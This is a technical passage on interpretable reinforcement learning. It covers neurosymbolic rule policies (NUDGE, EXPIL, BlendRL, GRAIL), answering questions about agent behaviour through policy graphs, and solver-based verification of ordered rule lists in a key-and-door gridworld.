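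The network helps choose the candidates, but the final weights depend on reward, so its role is smaller than that of a teacher from which a rule list is extracted.

The guided search needed as few as six rules in a game with three fish, and eight in Loot, a game with keys and chests. Without guidance, the search used 30 and 40 rules, and these longer programs performed worse. The rules also still worked after some changes to the games that caused a network trained with PPO, a standard method, to fail. When the chests in Loot had different colours, the rule agent scored 5.63 and the network 0.83. With five enemies instead of one in GetOut, they scored 3.60 and −20.88. In the Atari game Freeway, however, NUDGE scored 21.4 with rules from an expert, while a network scored 25.8.

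In another test, colour determines which fish are dangerous. Delfosse and colleagues manually replaced the size predicate with a colour predicate, so the agent didn't adapt on its own.

Delfosse and colleagues also chose the names of the rules, based on each rule's apparent purpose. In the fish game, the rule named `up_to_eat` makes the agent swim up if a bigger fish is to its left. The agent is supposed to avoid bigger fish, so either the label or the printed rule is wrong. A reader who looked only at the label would misunderstand what the agent does.

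### Inventing predicates

NUDGE's designers supplied predicates such as `closeby` and `has_key`. *EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) reports that NUDGE scored −26.1 in GetOut without predicates made for the task, which is worse than random play.

Some systems invent their own predicates. In Jiang and Luo's stacking program, `pred1(x, y)` is true when x is on something and y is the top of a column. The two conditions are unrelated, and Jiang and Luo say the predicate has no meaningful interpretation. It is useful only as part of other rules.

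EXPIL tries to make invented predicates easier to interpret by building them from distance and direction. It also has a ready-made test for whether an object exists. For GetOut, it divides distance into 100 narrow ranges and direction into 90, and makes each range a possible predicate for a pair of objects. It then looks at 800 recorded states for each action of a trained teacher and calculates two scores:

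- *Necessity* is the average truth value of the predicate in states where the teacher took the action.
- *Sufficiency* is one minus its average truth value in states where the teacher did something else.

Suppose the recordings contain 100 states in which the teacher jumped and 100 in which it didn't.

| Distance to the enemy | True when the teacher jumped | True when it didn't | Necessity | Sufficiency |
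|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 30 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 to 0.06 | 40 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 0.30 to 0.31 | 5 | 45 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Any of the three | 75 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Either of the first two | 70 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

No single range covers most of the jumps, so EXPIL joins ranges with "or" and removes the least helpful ones until sufficiency is high enough. In GetOut, this produced a predicate called `InvP1`, which is true when the enemy is between 0.04 and 0.08 away. Sha and colleagues interpret it as a safe distance for jumping.

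This interpretation is plausible, but the scores measure only how often a condition accompanies the teacher's action. A distance that happened to be common during jumps would also score well. The predicate is false at 0.03, where the enemy is even closer, and its definition doesn't explain why.

| Game | Random play | Human | PPO network | NUDGE without task predicates | EXPIL | Rules in EXPIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
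| GetOut | −22.5 | 13.5 | 3.8 | −26.1 | 13.7 | 27 |
| Loot | 0.6 | 5.7 | 4.5 | −0.2 | 4.3 | 101 |
| Three fish | −0.7 | 2.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 59 |

EXPIL matched human players in GetOut and came close to the network in Loot, so the invented predicates work. But a person has to read 101 rules to understand its Loot agent, compared with eight for NUDGE's, and many of EXPIL's conditions are narrow ranges of angles. Sha and colleagues also acknowledge that when one rule recommends jumping away from an enemy and another recommends going to the key, learned weights decide between them. The rules therefore explain why each action was recommended, but not why the agent chose one over the other.

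### Translating between a network and a program

A different approach is to build a network whose parts behave like logical connectives. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, use one layer of "and" nodes followed by one layer of "or" nodes. Inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false, and each node calculates

y = tanh( Σ wᵢxᵢ + b ),  where b = δ( max |wᵢ| − Σ |wᵢ| )

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Here δ sets the type of node, 1 for "and" and −1 for "or", and is not the surprise from earlier. With two inputs of weight 6, an "and" node has b = 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the sum is 12 − 6 = 6 and y is almost 1. If only one is true, the sum is −6 and y is almost −1. An "or" node has b = 6, so one true input is enough to make y almost 1.

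During training the weights can take any value. To get a program, Baugh and colleagues remove connections that make little or no difference to the agent's behaviour, round each remaining weight to −6, 0 or 6, and remove unnecessary connections again. Each node then becomes a rule, where a weight of −6 means `not`. If the agent should always take the same action in a given state, the result is an answer set program. If it needs to act randomly, for example because two places that require different actions look identical, they round only the "and" layer and write a program that attaches probabilities to the actions.

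For deterministic policies, the rules can also be translated back into a network. Baugh and colleagues trained an agent to open three doors and walk to the end of a corridor, then changed the task so that the agent had to toggle the goal instead of stepping onto it. They edited the agent's rules and turned them back into a network, and the agent completed the new task in the fewest possible steps without retraining. An ordinary network trained on the original corridor failed the new task.

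Rounding is the weak point because it can change a node's output. In one run, an "or" node combined three inputs with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one state, the inputs were −0.51, 0.92 and −0.78, and the node's output was −0.86, or false. After rounding, all three weights were 6 and the inputs were −1, 1 and −1, so the output became true. The input with the smallest original weight had as much influence as the one with the largest, and the program recommended two actions at once.

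This happened in only one of the 26 corridor runs in which the agent had learned the task. In another six runs, the agent never learned it. In a simplified game of blackjack, rounding cut the share of games won from 42.2% to 40.8%. In a taxi game with 300 starting positions, the processed networks got stuck from an average of 3.3 of them. Baugh and colleagues proved that the program and the network are equivalent, but the proof applies to the network after rounding. If the original network still makes the decisions, the program only approximates it. The proof also doesn't cover predicates that the network invents from raw observations.

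Reading the corridor program's rules also reveals a possible weakness. Under the definitions that Baugh and colleagues print, the agent walks forward if there is a wall in the top right corner of its view. The rule has no condition about the cell ahead. This works because the corridor's layout never changes, but the agent might fail in a different corridor.

### Sharing control with a network

Rules are a poor way to express fine movements, such as dodging a falling coconut. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, therefore run a rule policy and a network side by side and mix their action probabilities:

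π(a) = β π_network(a) + (1 − β) π_rules(a)

The weight β depends on the state. In the Atari game Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders to rescue a young kangaroo, the mixing rules give control to the network when a monkey or coconut is nearby and to the action rules when nothing is around. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote the rules and the code for their predicates, and training adjusted the weights. Shindo and colleagues deliberately didn't tell GPT-4o that the player can punch monkeys, so the network had to learn this itself.

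In the table, a score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches a human player. DQN is another standard way to train a network.

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN network | 98.4 | 61.3 | 3.5 |
| PPO network | 26.1 | 14.8 | 28.4 |
| NUDGE, rules only | 112.1 | −3.6 | 1.7 |
| BlendRL, rules and network | 474.4 | 94.7 | 48.4 |

The combination beat both the networks and the rules, but it made the agent's actions harder to explain. Suppose β is 0.7, the network gives punching a probability of 80% and climbing 10%, and the rules give punching 0% and climbing 90%. The agent then punches with a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% and climbs with a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34%. The rules account for 0.27 ÷ 0.34 = 79% of the probability of climbing and none of the probability of punching.

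Shindo and colleagues plot 1,000 steps of play in Kangaroo and Seaquest, and in both games control passes back and forth between the rules and the network. In Seaquest it shifts towards the network during training, because the agent survives longer as it improves and so meets more enemies. The rules therefore explain the least when the agent is in danger, which is often when people most want an explanation. A map shows which pixels influenced the network, but it doesn't give a reason as a rule does. The size of β also depends on a training bonus for keeping both parts in use, so it doesn't purely measure how much each part is needed.

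### Learning what a named predicate means

BlendRL still depends on a person or a language model to define predicates such as `left_of`, and the right definition varies from game to game. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" is useful only if the player is on the same platform as the ladder. In Seaquest, a diver can be to the right at any depth. In Skiing, the position of the flags ahead matters because the player has to steer before reaching them.

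GRAIL, a system from April 2026 by Shindo and colleagues, builds on BlendRL and replaces each hand-written definition with a small network. The network takes the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects, divided by the width and height of the screen, and outputs a truth value.

Trained on reward alone, such a network might learn any meaning that helps the agent. GRAIL therefore uses a language model to write a general definition of each predicate as code. During training, it compares the learned and general definitions at 2,401 evenly spaced offsets and adds a penalty for differences. The penalty's weight can shrink during training. If it falls steadily from 0.3 to zero, for example, only reward shapes the meaning by the end.

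GRAIL learns the meanings in an easier version of the game, which has no enemies and in which the rules alone determine the agent's actions. The table shows average returns at this stage.

| Source of the definitions | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 3,683 | 983 |
| Claude, used unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| GPT-4o, used unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
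| GRAIL, starting from Claude | 3,625 | 981 |
| GRAIL, starting from GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| No predicates (PPO network) | 1,045 | 453 |

In Kangaroo, GRAIL nearly matched the expert's definitions, while neither the language models nor reward could do so alone. In Seaquest, however, reward alone did better than GRAIL with GPT-4o, and in Skiing, GPT-4o's definitions worked slightly better before training than after.

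Shindo and colleagues then kept the meanings fixed, restored the enemies and trained a blended agent. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest return, 8,155, but reached the young kangaroo only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL with expert definitions. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest return, 4,706, but never rescued all six divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o did so 1.05 times per episode. BlendRL's program included rules for collecting divers, so a reader who took those rules as a summary of its behaviour would have wrongly expected it to rescue all six.

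The learned meanings can also stop matching the predicates' names. In some Kangaroo runs, `left_of_ladder` was true of a ladder on a different platform, and `on_ladder` was biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching it earns a large reward. Shindo and colleagues report that such errors typically arise when the penalty is too weak. But performance in Kangaroo improved as the learned meanings diverged from the language model's definitions, so a penalty strong enough to preserve the ordinary meanings would also limit the score.

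A predicate trained on reward can drift from the meaning its name suggests. For example, an agent may have the rule that it goes right if it is left of a ladder. Training pushes `left_of` to be true wherever going right increases reward, whether or not a ladder is actually to the right. If the predicate drifted all the way, the text of the rule would stay the same, but the explanation "it went right because it was left of the ladder" would mean only "it went right because going right tends to increase reward".

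High scores don't rule this out. In Seaquest, the agent trained on reward alone scored 953, close to the expert's 983, although nothing in that training tied the predicates to their names. Examining what the predicates mean directly is more informative. Each of GRAIL's predicate networks has 2,305 adjustable numbers, too many to interpret one by one, but only two inputs, so Shindo and colleagues could draw its output as a map around each ladder, which is how they found the mistaken platforms.

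## Answering questions about an agent's behaviour

People usually have one question about an agent, such as when it toggles or why it isn't moving, and few want to read a complete log or rule list to find the answer. A program can answer many such questions with a calculation on recorded atoms or on rules.

Suppose a program records 100 episodes in the key-and-door scene, each limited to 40 steps, and keeps three atoms for every step. In ten of the episodes, the agent reaches the step limit without picking up the key.

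| Situation | `facing(agent, door)` | `carrying(agent, key)` | `locked(door)` | Steps | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for the key | no | no | yes | 1,000 | 90 pick up, 910 move or turn |
| Taking the key to the door | no | yes | yes | 500 | 500 move or turn |
| At the locked door | yes | yes | yes | 100 | 90 toggle, 10 turn away |
| At the open door | yes | yes | no | 90 | 90 step forward |
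| Walking to the goal | no | yes | no | 540 | 540 move or turn |

### "When do you toggle?"

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, answer questions about when an agent takes a given action by finding a short formula and using a template to turn it into a sentence. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the method to teams of agents. The program sorts the recorded situations into targets, where the agent took the action at least once, and non-targets, where it never did. It then looks for the shortest formula that is true of every target and false of every non-target.

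In the recording, the only target is the third row. No single atom separates it from the others, because the agent also faces the door when it is open, carries the key on its way there, and starts with the door locked. Two atoms are enough:

```
facing(agent, door) ∧ locked(door)
```

The answer is therefore "I toggle when I am facing the door and it is locked". It leaves out the key because the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which finds the formula, merges combinations that differ in one atom and drops that atom. Here it merges "facing a locked door with the key" and "facing a locked door without the key". The agent never entered the second situation, so it is neither a target nor a non-target, and the algorithm can put it on whichever side gives a shorter formula. If the program counted unrecorded situations as non-targets, the key would be in the answer. Both formulas fit the recording, so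 we can't tell from it which is true of the agent.

A rare action can also change the answer. If the agent had toggled once in the 500 steps it spent taking the key to the door, the second row would be a target too. The shortest formula would then be `carrying(agent, key) ∧ locked(door)`, which doesn't include facing the door.

Finding the shortest formula can be slow, because the work can grow in proportion to 3ⁿ ÷ ln n for n true-or-false variables. One task used by Boggess and colleagues has three rescue robots with six predicates each, so n is 18 and 3ⁿ ÷ ln n is about 134 million. They reduce n by asking a person which robots and predicates are relevant to each action. A question about rescuing the victim needs only two predicates per robot, which lowers the figure to about 407. The measured time fell from 72.4 to 1.2 milliseconds. With four robots, the method took 31.4 milliseconds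 with this filtering and had not finished after an hour without it.

The filter also removes accidental conditions. Without it, the program reported that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and a certain ground robot either doesn't detect the fire or doesn't detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle have nothing to do with the rescue. But the filter can also hide real dependencies. If the drone had learned to wait whenever a fire was near, an explanation restricted to predicates about the victim could not include that condition.

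### "Why aren't you toggling?"

To answer a "why not" question, Boggess and colleagues use the same algorithm with different lists. The only target is the present situation, and the non-targets are the situations in which the agent did take the action. The algorithm returns a shortest difference between the present situation and the non-targets.

When the agent is carrying the key across the room, its situation differs by a single atom from the one in which it toggles, so the answer to "Why aren't you toggling?" is "because I am not facing the door".

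At the start of an episode, two atoms differ, and either one distinguishes the situations. The algorithm may return either "because I am not facing the door" or "because I am not carrying the key", since they are equally short. A user who hears only the first might expect the agent to toggle as soon as it reaches the door, even without the key. Listing every atom that differs would avoid this, but would make answers longer when the vocabulary is large.

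### "What would you do if you were facing the door?"

A program can answer this question by counting. For any condition φ, the estimated probability of action a is:

P(a | φ) = (steps where φ held and the agent chose a) ÷ (steps where φ held)

The agent faced the door in 190 steps. It toggled in 90 of them (47%), stepped forward in 90 (47%) and turned away in 10 (5%). Asking specifically about a locked door breaks the tie, since the agent then toggles 90% of the time.

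Such an answer depends on the environment as well as the agent. Suppose the recording included 300 more episodes in which the door was already open and the agent stepped through it once. Toggling would then make up 90 ÷ 490 = 18% of the steps facing the door, down from 47%, although the agent would behave exactly as before in each situation.

The method is fast because it doesn't need to find a formula. Boggess and colleagues answered "what" questions for 19 warehouse robots in about 20 milliseconds. Their version returns only the most frequent relevant action, which keeps the answer short but doesn't show how close the alternatives were. The method can't determine what the agent would do at the locked door without the key, because the calculation is 0 ÷ 0.

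### "Why did you toggle?"

When an agent uses rules to choose its actions, a program can explain an action by returning the rule that applied and the facts that satisfied its conditions. In Garrido-Merchán's ordered lists, the rule that applies is the first one whose conditions hold.

At the locked door with the key, his eight-rule list for this scene toggles because of rule 3, whose conditions are `facing_door` and `carrying_key`. The rules above it are part of the reason too. Rule 1 didn't apply because there was no open path to the goal, and rule 2 didn't because the agent wasn't facing the key. If B₁, B₂ and so on are the conditions of the rules, rule i decides the action exactly when this is true:

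Bᵢ ∧ ¬B₁ ∧ ¬B₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Bᵢ₋₁

For a rule far down a long list, the complete reason is a long formula, even if the rule itself is short.

A fact can help satisfy a rule without affecting the agent's action. If we take away the key, the agent still toggles, under rule 4. If we instead turn the agent away from the door, it stops toggling. A program can find the facts that do affect the action by changing one fact at a time and running the rules again. This works even in situations that no agent has ever entered, because the rules give an action for every state.

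These answers explain the rule list, which in this scene disagrees with the network in about 9% of states.

### A yes-or-no question that Prolog gets wrong

Someone may want to ask whether the agent would toggle in a certain state. The obvious query to the Prolog version of the list returns "yes" for every state.

Here are the first two rules and the last. In Prolog, `:-` means "if", capital letters are variables, and `!` is the instruction to stop searching for other rules:

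```
act(S, A)       :- next_step(S, goal, A), !.
act(S, pickup)  :- facing_key(S), !.
...
act(S, toggle).
```

At the start of an episode, the correct action might be to turn left towards the key, under rule 5. Suppose we call this state `s0` and ask:

```
?- act(s0, toggle).
```

Prolog tries each rule with the action already set to `toggle`. Rule 1 fails because toggling is never the next step on a path to the goal. Prolog skips rule 2 because its action is `pickup`. Rules 3 and 4 fail because the agent isn't facing the door. Rule 5 should have determined the action, but it fails because toggling isn't a step towards the key either. None of these rules reaches its `!`, so Prolog continues to the last rule. That rule has no conditions and chooses `toggle`, so Prolog returns "yes".

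When the agent is facing the door, rule 3 or 4 produces the same answer, even if rule 1 should have sent the agent forward. The correct query leaves the action open and compares it afterwards:

```
?- act(s0, A), A == toggle.
```

Now rule 5 sets `A` to `turn_left`, its `!` ends the search, and the comparison fails, so the answer is "no". Setting `A` to `toggle` before calling `act` would bring the mistake back. A programmer can also prevent this mistake in the rules themselves by assigning the action only after the `!`, as in `act(S, A) :- facing_key(S), !, A = pickup`.

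The mistake is easy to miss because the program controls the agent well in normal use, where queries always return an action and never include a proposed one. But a test that used the wrong query to look for forbidden toggling would report a violation everywhere.

### Policy graphs and intentions

The answers so far concern single steps, but people often want to know what an action is for, which requires following behaviour over time. A *policy graph* has a node for each recorded set of atoms and an arrow for each change from one set to another. Each arrow from node s to node s′ has a probability P(s′, a | s), the share of visits to s in which the agent took action a and arrived in s′.

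Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, add goals to such graphs. A person first proposes a *desire*, which consists of a set of states and an action the agent is supposed to want to take there. In the key-and-door scene, one desire could be to toggle when facing the locked door. The agent's *intention* in a state is then the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire:

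I(s) = P(fulfilling the desire now) + Σ P(s′, a | s) × I(s′)

The sum covers every other transition from s. The recording above gives these values:

- At the locked door, the agent toggles 90% of the time and otherwise goes back to carrying the key elsewhere, so I(door) = 0.9 + 0.1 × I(carrying).
- While it carries the key elsewhere, 100 of 500 steps lead to the door and the rest leave the situation unchanged. It always gets there eventually, so I(carrying) = I(door), and both are 1.
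- While it looks for the key, 900 of 1,000 steps change nothing, 90 pick up the key and 10 end the episode. So I(looking) = 0.9 × I(looking) + 0.09 × 1, which gives 0.9.

This allows a different kind of answer to "why", such as that the agent picked up the key because doing so raised the probability of opening the door from 90% to 100%. To explain how the agent will open the door, a program can follow the arrows to the states with the highest intention.

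A user also chooses a *commitment threshold*, the lowest probability that counts as an intention. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent intends to open the door in all three situations, which cover 72% of its steps, and it succeeds 94% of the time. With a threshold of 0.95, it has the intention only once it holds the key, which covers 27% of its steps, and it always succeeds. Raising the threshold makes the explanations more dependable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

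Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup. In one kitchen, with a threshold of 0.5, one agent had an intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with 91% certainty. In another, agents that specialised in delivery had an intention only about 15% of the time. Some answers were too weak to be useful. For example, the explanation for why an agent interacted with the object in front of it was that this had a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01 in its intention to deliver soup.

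The word "intention" overstates what is calculated, because the score only forecasts what will happen. It is high for anything the agent is bound to do, whether or not training rewarded it. Even an agent that acted at random reliably fulfilled its "intentions" in the rare states from which random moves nearly always led to the desired action. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that the agent spent less than 0.1% of its time in such states, so checking how often an intention occurs can reveal this problem. The check doesn't identify side effects that are both common and reliable.

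### Graphs for agents in mobile networks

Duttagupta and colleagues used SYMBXRL's graphs, whose nodes are actions, to compare two versions of the user-scheduling agent. One was trained with DQN and the other with Soft Actor-Critic, which learns probabilities for the actions instead of always choosing the one with the highest estimated value.

For one group of users, the DQN agent had a dominant node, in which it scheduled the highest number of users. It made this choice 58% of the time and repeated it at the next step 90% of the time, so it made the same choice for an average of ten steps in a row. The Soft Actor-Critic agent spread its choices over several nodes and often switched between scheduling fewer and more users.

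A list of rewards would not show this clear difference. Duttagupta and colleagues also conclude that the DQN agent's policy is more efficient for this group, but the graph alone is not enough evidence for that. It shows how often an agent schedules many users, but not whether the data gets through. The nodes also contain no information about the state, so the graph can't show when or why the agent switches.

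The graphs in SIA, by Jabbari and colleagues, have states as nodes and actions as arrows, with a separate graph for each measurement. Each graph stores how often the agent chose each action in each state and what reward followed. SIA uses these records to calculate an *influence score*, which estimates how much each measurement contributed to a decision:

1. For each measurement k, look up P_k, the share of each action when the measurement was in its present symbolic state.
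2. Average these distributions over all measurements to get a baseline, P₀.
3. Calculate how far P_k is from the baseline, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ P_k(a) log( P_k(a) ÷ P₀(a) ).
4. Multiply D by a factor that is 1 if the agent chose the action that is most common for this measurement. For actions on a scale, such as bitrates, the factor is exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²), where d is the distance between the two actions and σ sets how quickly the factor falls.

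Suppose a video agent can choose a low or a high bitrate and chooses the low one. With natural logarithms, d = 1 between the two bitrates and σ = 0.5, three measurements might have these scores:

| Measurement | Low | High | Divergence from baseline | Factor | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 90% | 10% | 0.226 | 1 | 0.226 |
| Buffer level | 55% | 45% | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |
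| Last bitrate | 35% | 65% | 0.127 | 0.135 | 0.017 |
| Baseline | 60% | 40% | | | |

The explanation would be that the agent chose the low bitrate mainly because of the throughput. This is reasonable here, but the baseline is an average of the measurements. If all three had pointed to the low bitrate 99% of the time, each would have equalled the baseline and scored zero, which would imply that none of them influenced the decision, even though they all supported it.

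SIA takes 0.65 milliseconds to produce an explanation, compared with 141 for SHAP and 159 for LIME, two standard methods that also estimate how much each input matters. SHAP and LIME generate many altered versions of the input and analyse how the agent responds to them. SIA is over 200 times faster because it only looks up stored counts, without running the network. Its score therefore describes the agent's past choices and doesn't test the present one.

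### Frequencies and causes

Looking up the likely actions for a given state, which Jabbari and colleagues call causal querying, relies on counts, which don't show what caused an action. In the key-and-door recording, the agent was carrying the key every time it toggled. Because it always fetched the key first, the recording would look the same whether the network checked for the key or ignored it and toggled at any locked door.

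Comparisons of reward have the same problem. In SIA's graph for an agent that schedules users, the average reward was 0.73 when the agent gave all resources to the group with the best signal and 0.80 when it gave that group 85%. Jabbari and colleagues trace this to a flaw in the reward, whose fairness term barely changes once users have received a lot of data. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading the reward formula. The two averages don't show that the agent would have earned 0.80 by choosing 85% where it chose 100%, because they come from different moments and more than one group was present in only 17% of steps.

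A better test is to change something and observe the result. Jabbari and colleagues did this with a video agent that received bandwidth as three past values, the current one and four forecasts, but throughput as seven past values and the current one. Its choices were most closely related to the throughput of two steps earlier, and the researchers suspected that it was confusing positions in the two lists. They built a new agent that used the same layout for all such inputs. Its average bitrate was 9.0% higher than that of an agent without forecasts, whereas the earlier agent had gained only 1.8%. But the new agent also received forecasts of throughput and delay, and its forecasts came from a different model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the layout.

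### Comparing the chosen course with an alternative

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that policy graphs can't properly explain why an agent didn't take another action, especially one it rarely or never took. Such an explanation requires knowing what would have happened if the agent had taken that action. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) meets this requirement by assuming that the agent knows the exact effect of every action and chooses the course of action that best satisfies a set of written rules.

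In one example, a robot is sent to a shop that sells glasses and a watch, with money for only one. A strong rule forbids it from leaving with anything it hasn't paid for, and a weaker rule requires it to leave with everything. The penalty for a course of action under each rule is the number of objects for which it breaks that rule. Breaking the weaker rule for fewer objects can never make up for breaking the stronger one.

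| Course | Stronger rule: unpaid items taken | Weaker rule: items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Take both and pay for the watch | 1 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

In one example, a robot buys glasses but not a watch. When a user asks why something happened, the program first checks whether it did. If the user asks why the robot bought nothing, the program replies that it bought the glasses. If the user is right about what happened, the program looks for a possible course of action with a different outcome. The robot had no way to buy both items, so if the user asks why it didn't, the program answers that this was impossible. If an alternative exists, the program compares which rules each course of action breaks. The robot could have bought the watch instead without breaking a more important rule, so the program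 reports that the choice was arbitrary. The robot could also have left with both items, but only by stealing one.

The user can then ask what the robot would have done and which rules it would have broken. A reply that gives both is easier to challenge than a list of logical atoms, because the user can disagree with a rule or its priority.

Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, apply the same idea to an answer set program that schedules nurses. If a user asks why a nurse called Zelda has a certain Saturday off, their program adds a constraint that forbids that day off, solves the whole problem again and reports which policies the new schedule violates. In this example, the new schedule violates Zelda's preference for having Saturdays off.

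The second search can be too large to finish. When asked why a nurse called Howard didn't get a day shift, the program stopped searching after five seconds and based its explanation on the latest schedule it had found, in which another nurse lost her preferred shift. It still reported that all possible schedules would violate policies, which an unfinished search can't show, because the schedules it hadn't checked might have included one with no violations.

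Both methods explain agents that choose by comparing courses of action under rules, which a trained network may not do. The same comparison could show that the network's course of action was better than the alternative, which may be all an owner needs to know, but not that the network chose it for that reason. In the key-and-door scene, for example, leaving the key would have made the goal unreachable, but the network might simply pick up every key it sees.

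### Learning a model by questioning the agent

Kasenberg and colleagues start from a complete model of the agent's world. When there is none, a program can try to learn one by giving the agent tasks, as in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022). Their program can't see the agent's inner workings. It needs a set of predicates that the user understands and a simulator in which the agent can act, and it returns a list of things the agent can do, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes.

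The program keeps track of the models that are still possible and looks for a task for which they predict different outcomes. A few well-chosen tasks can rule out models that would remain possible after thousands of ordinary episodes. Suppose the program has observed the agent opening the door but hasn't determined whether this requires the key. For each atom, a model can require that it is true, require that it is false, or ignore it, so three atoms allow 3³ = 27 possible conditions for opening the door. The program could place the agent in front of the locked door, with no key within reach, and give it the task of opening the door. If the agent fails, every model in which the key is unnecessary is wrong.

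The method assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the program can see the whole state. It also learns what an agent *can* do rather than what it usually does; an agent may be able to open a door but never choose to. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that such methods treat behaviour as a series of steps towards a goal, whereas policy graphs make no assumption about how the agent decides.

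Situations missing from a recording matter in practice. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built their graphs from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps each. In a later run, an agent holding soup faced a counter with an onion on it, a state that was not in the graph. The agent got stuck, alternately turning and trying to interact with the counter, and the graph could not explain this behaviour.

For an agent that can't accept tasks, the closest equivalent is to construct the missing situation and check which action the network outputs. For example, someone could place the key-and-door agent in front of the locked door without the key and see whether it toggles. But the same three atoms cover many states that the network can distinguish, so one test shows only what the agent does in the state tested.

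## Checking an agent against requirements

An owner who wants the key-and-door agent never to toggle a locked door without the key needs to know whether it can ever break that rule, not just what it usually does. A check can determine this only for a particular set of states, so how useful the result is depends on which states the set covers.

| States covered | What the check needs | What a pass leaves open |
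|---|---|---|
| One recorded run | The recorded atoms and actions | Every situation that didn't come up |
| Every state the vocabulary can describe | The agent's rules as a formula | What happens over several steps |
| Every state the agent can reach | A model of what each action does | Worlds with more objects |
| Every state, for any number of objects | A proof that doesn't depend on the number | Whether the assumed facts about the world are true |

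The 100 recorded episodes used earlier pass the check because the agent was carrying the key all 90 times it toggled. But the agent never stood at the locked door without the key, so the episodes don't show what it would do in that situation.

If an agent meets a requirement in every state the vocabulary can describe, it also meets it in every state it can reach. This check can be too strict, because the vocabulary can also describe states that never occur, and the agent may fail only in those. Finding out whether the agent ever enters a state where it fails requires following it from step to step. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call checks of single decisions "step-wise" and checks of whole courses of action "multi-step". They warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still reach an unsafe state, because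 small errors add up.

### Turning an ordered list into a formula

To check an ordered rule list, a program needs a formula that specifies when the list selects each action. As in explanations, each rule's full condition requires that no rule above it applies. Rule 4 of Garrido-Merchán's eight-rule list, `toggle ← facing_door`, therefore determines the action when the agent faces the door without the key and neither of the first two rules applies.

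Leaving out the failures can produce a false proof. A programmer might enter the eight rules as separate "if … then" statements, along with the fact that the agent takes one action at a time. Rule 8 has no conditions, so it would then mean that the agent always toggles, while rule 7 would mean that the agent turns right whenever the cell ahead is blocked. The two rules contradict each other when a locked door is ahead, so no such state satisfies all the statements. A program searching for a violation in those states would find none, and the requirement would appear to hold. The programmer can guard against this by first checking whether the formulas allow any state in which the agent faces the locked door without the key.

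Rules with variables need more care. If an earlier rule applies when the agent faces some key, its failure means that the agent faces no key at all:

```
¬∃k ( key(k) ∧ facing(agent, k) )
```

This is the same as a statement about every key. An ordered list can therefore contain "for every" statements that nobody wrote explicitly. When several objects satisfy the same rule, the formula must either specify which one the program tries first or allow any of them. If the formula that allows any of them meets the requirement, the actual program does too.

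### Searching for a toggle without the key

For states in which the door is locked, the requirement is:

```
toggle ∧ facing_door → carrying_key
```

A solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To check the requirement, we give it the formula for the rule list together with the *negated* requirement:

```
toggle ∧ facing_door ∧ ¬carrying_key
```

If the solver finds a solution, that solution is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the requirement holds in every state the vocabulary can describe. Three of the eight rules toggle, so there are three cases.

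| Rule | When it decides the action | Can it break the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Facing the door with the key; rules 1 and 2 fail | No, the agent has the key |
| 4 | Facing the door without the key; rules 1 and 2 fail | Yes |
| 8 | Rules 1 to 7 all fail, so the agent isn't facing the door | No |

The solver returns the case for rule 4, where the agent faces the door, has no key, and has no open path to the goal. The list tests seven basic conditions, counting each statement like "there is a path to the key" as one. These conditions have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, eight of which break the requirement. Garrido-Merchán's prose description of the list omits rule 4, so someone who read only that description would expect the requirement to hold.

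The same method confirms that rule 3 is redundant, because the solver finds no state in which removing it changes the list's action.

Deleting rule 4 makes rule 3 necessary for opening the door, but the solver then finds another counterexample. Rule 8 can now apply when the agent faces the door without the key, there is no path to the key or the door, and the cell ahead is clear. This can't happen, because a locked door blocks the cell ahead, but we haven't given the solver that fact. Once we add `facing_door → ¬facing_clear` for locked doors, no counterexample remains, so the shorter list meets the requirement.

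### Whether the agent ever gets there

The solver found a state in which the original list would toggle without the key, but this doesn't show that the agent can reach that state. The published rules suggest that it can. Suppose the agent starts at column 1, row 3, facing right. The door is in the same row at column 4, and the key is at column 3, row 1. If turns and steps count equally, the shortest way to face the key takes four actions: two steps forward, a turn and another step. After the second step, the agent is directly in front of the door. Rule 4 comes before the rule for walking to the key, so the agent toggles. If toggling has no effect on the locked door, the agent keeps toggling until time runs out.

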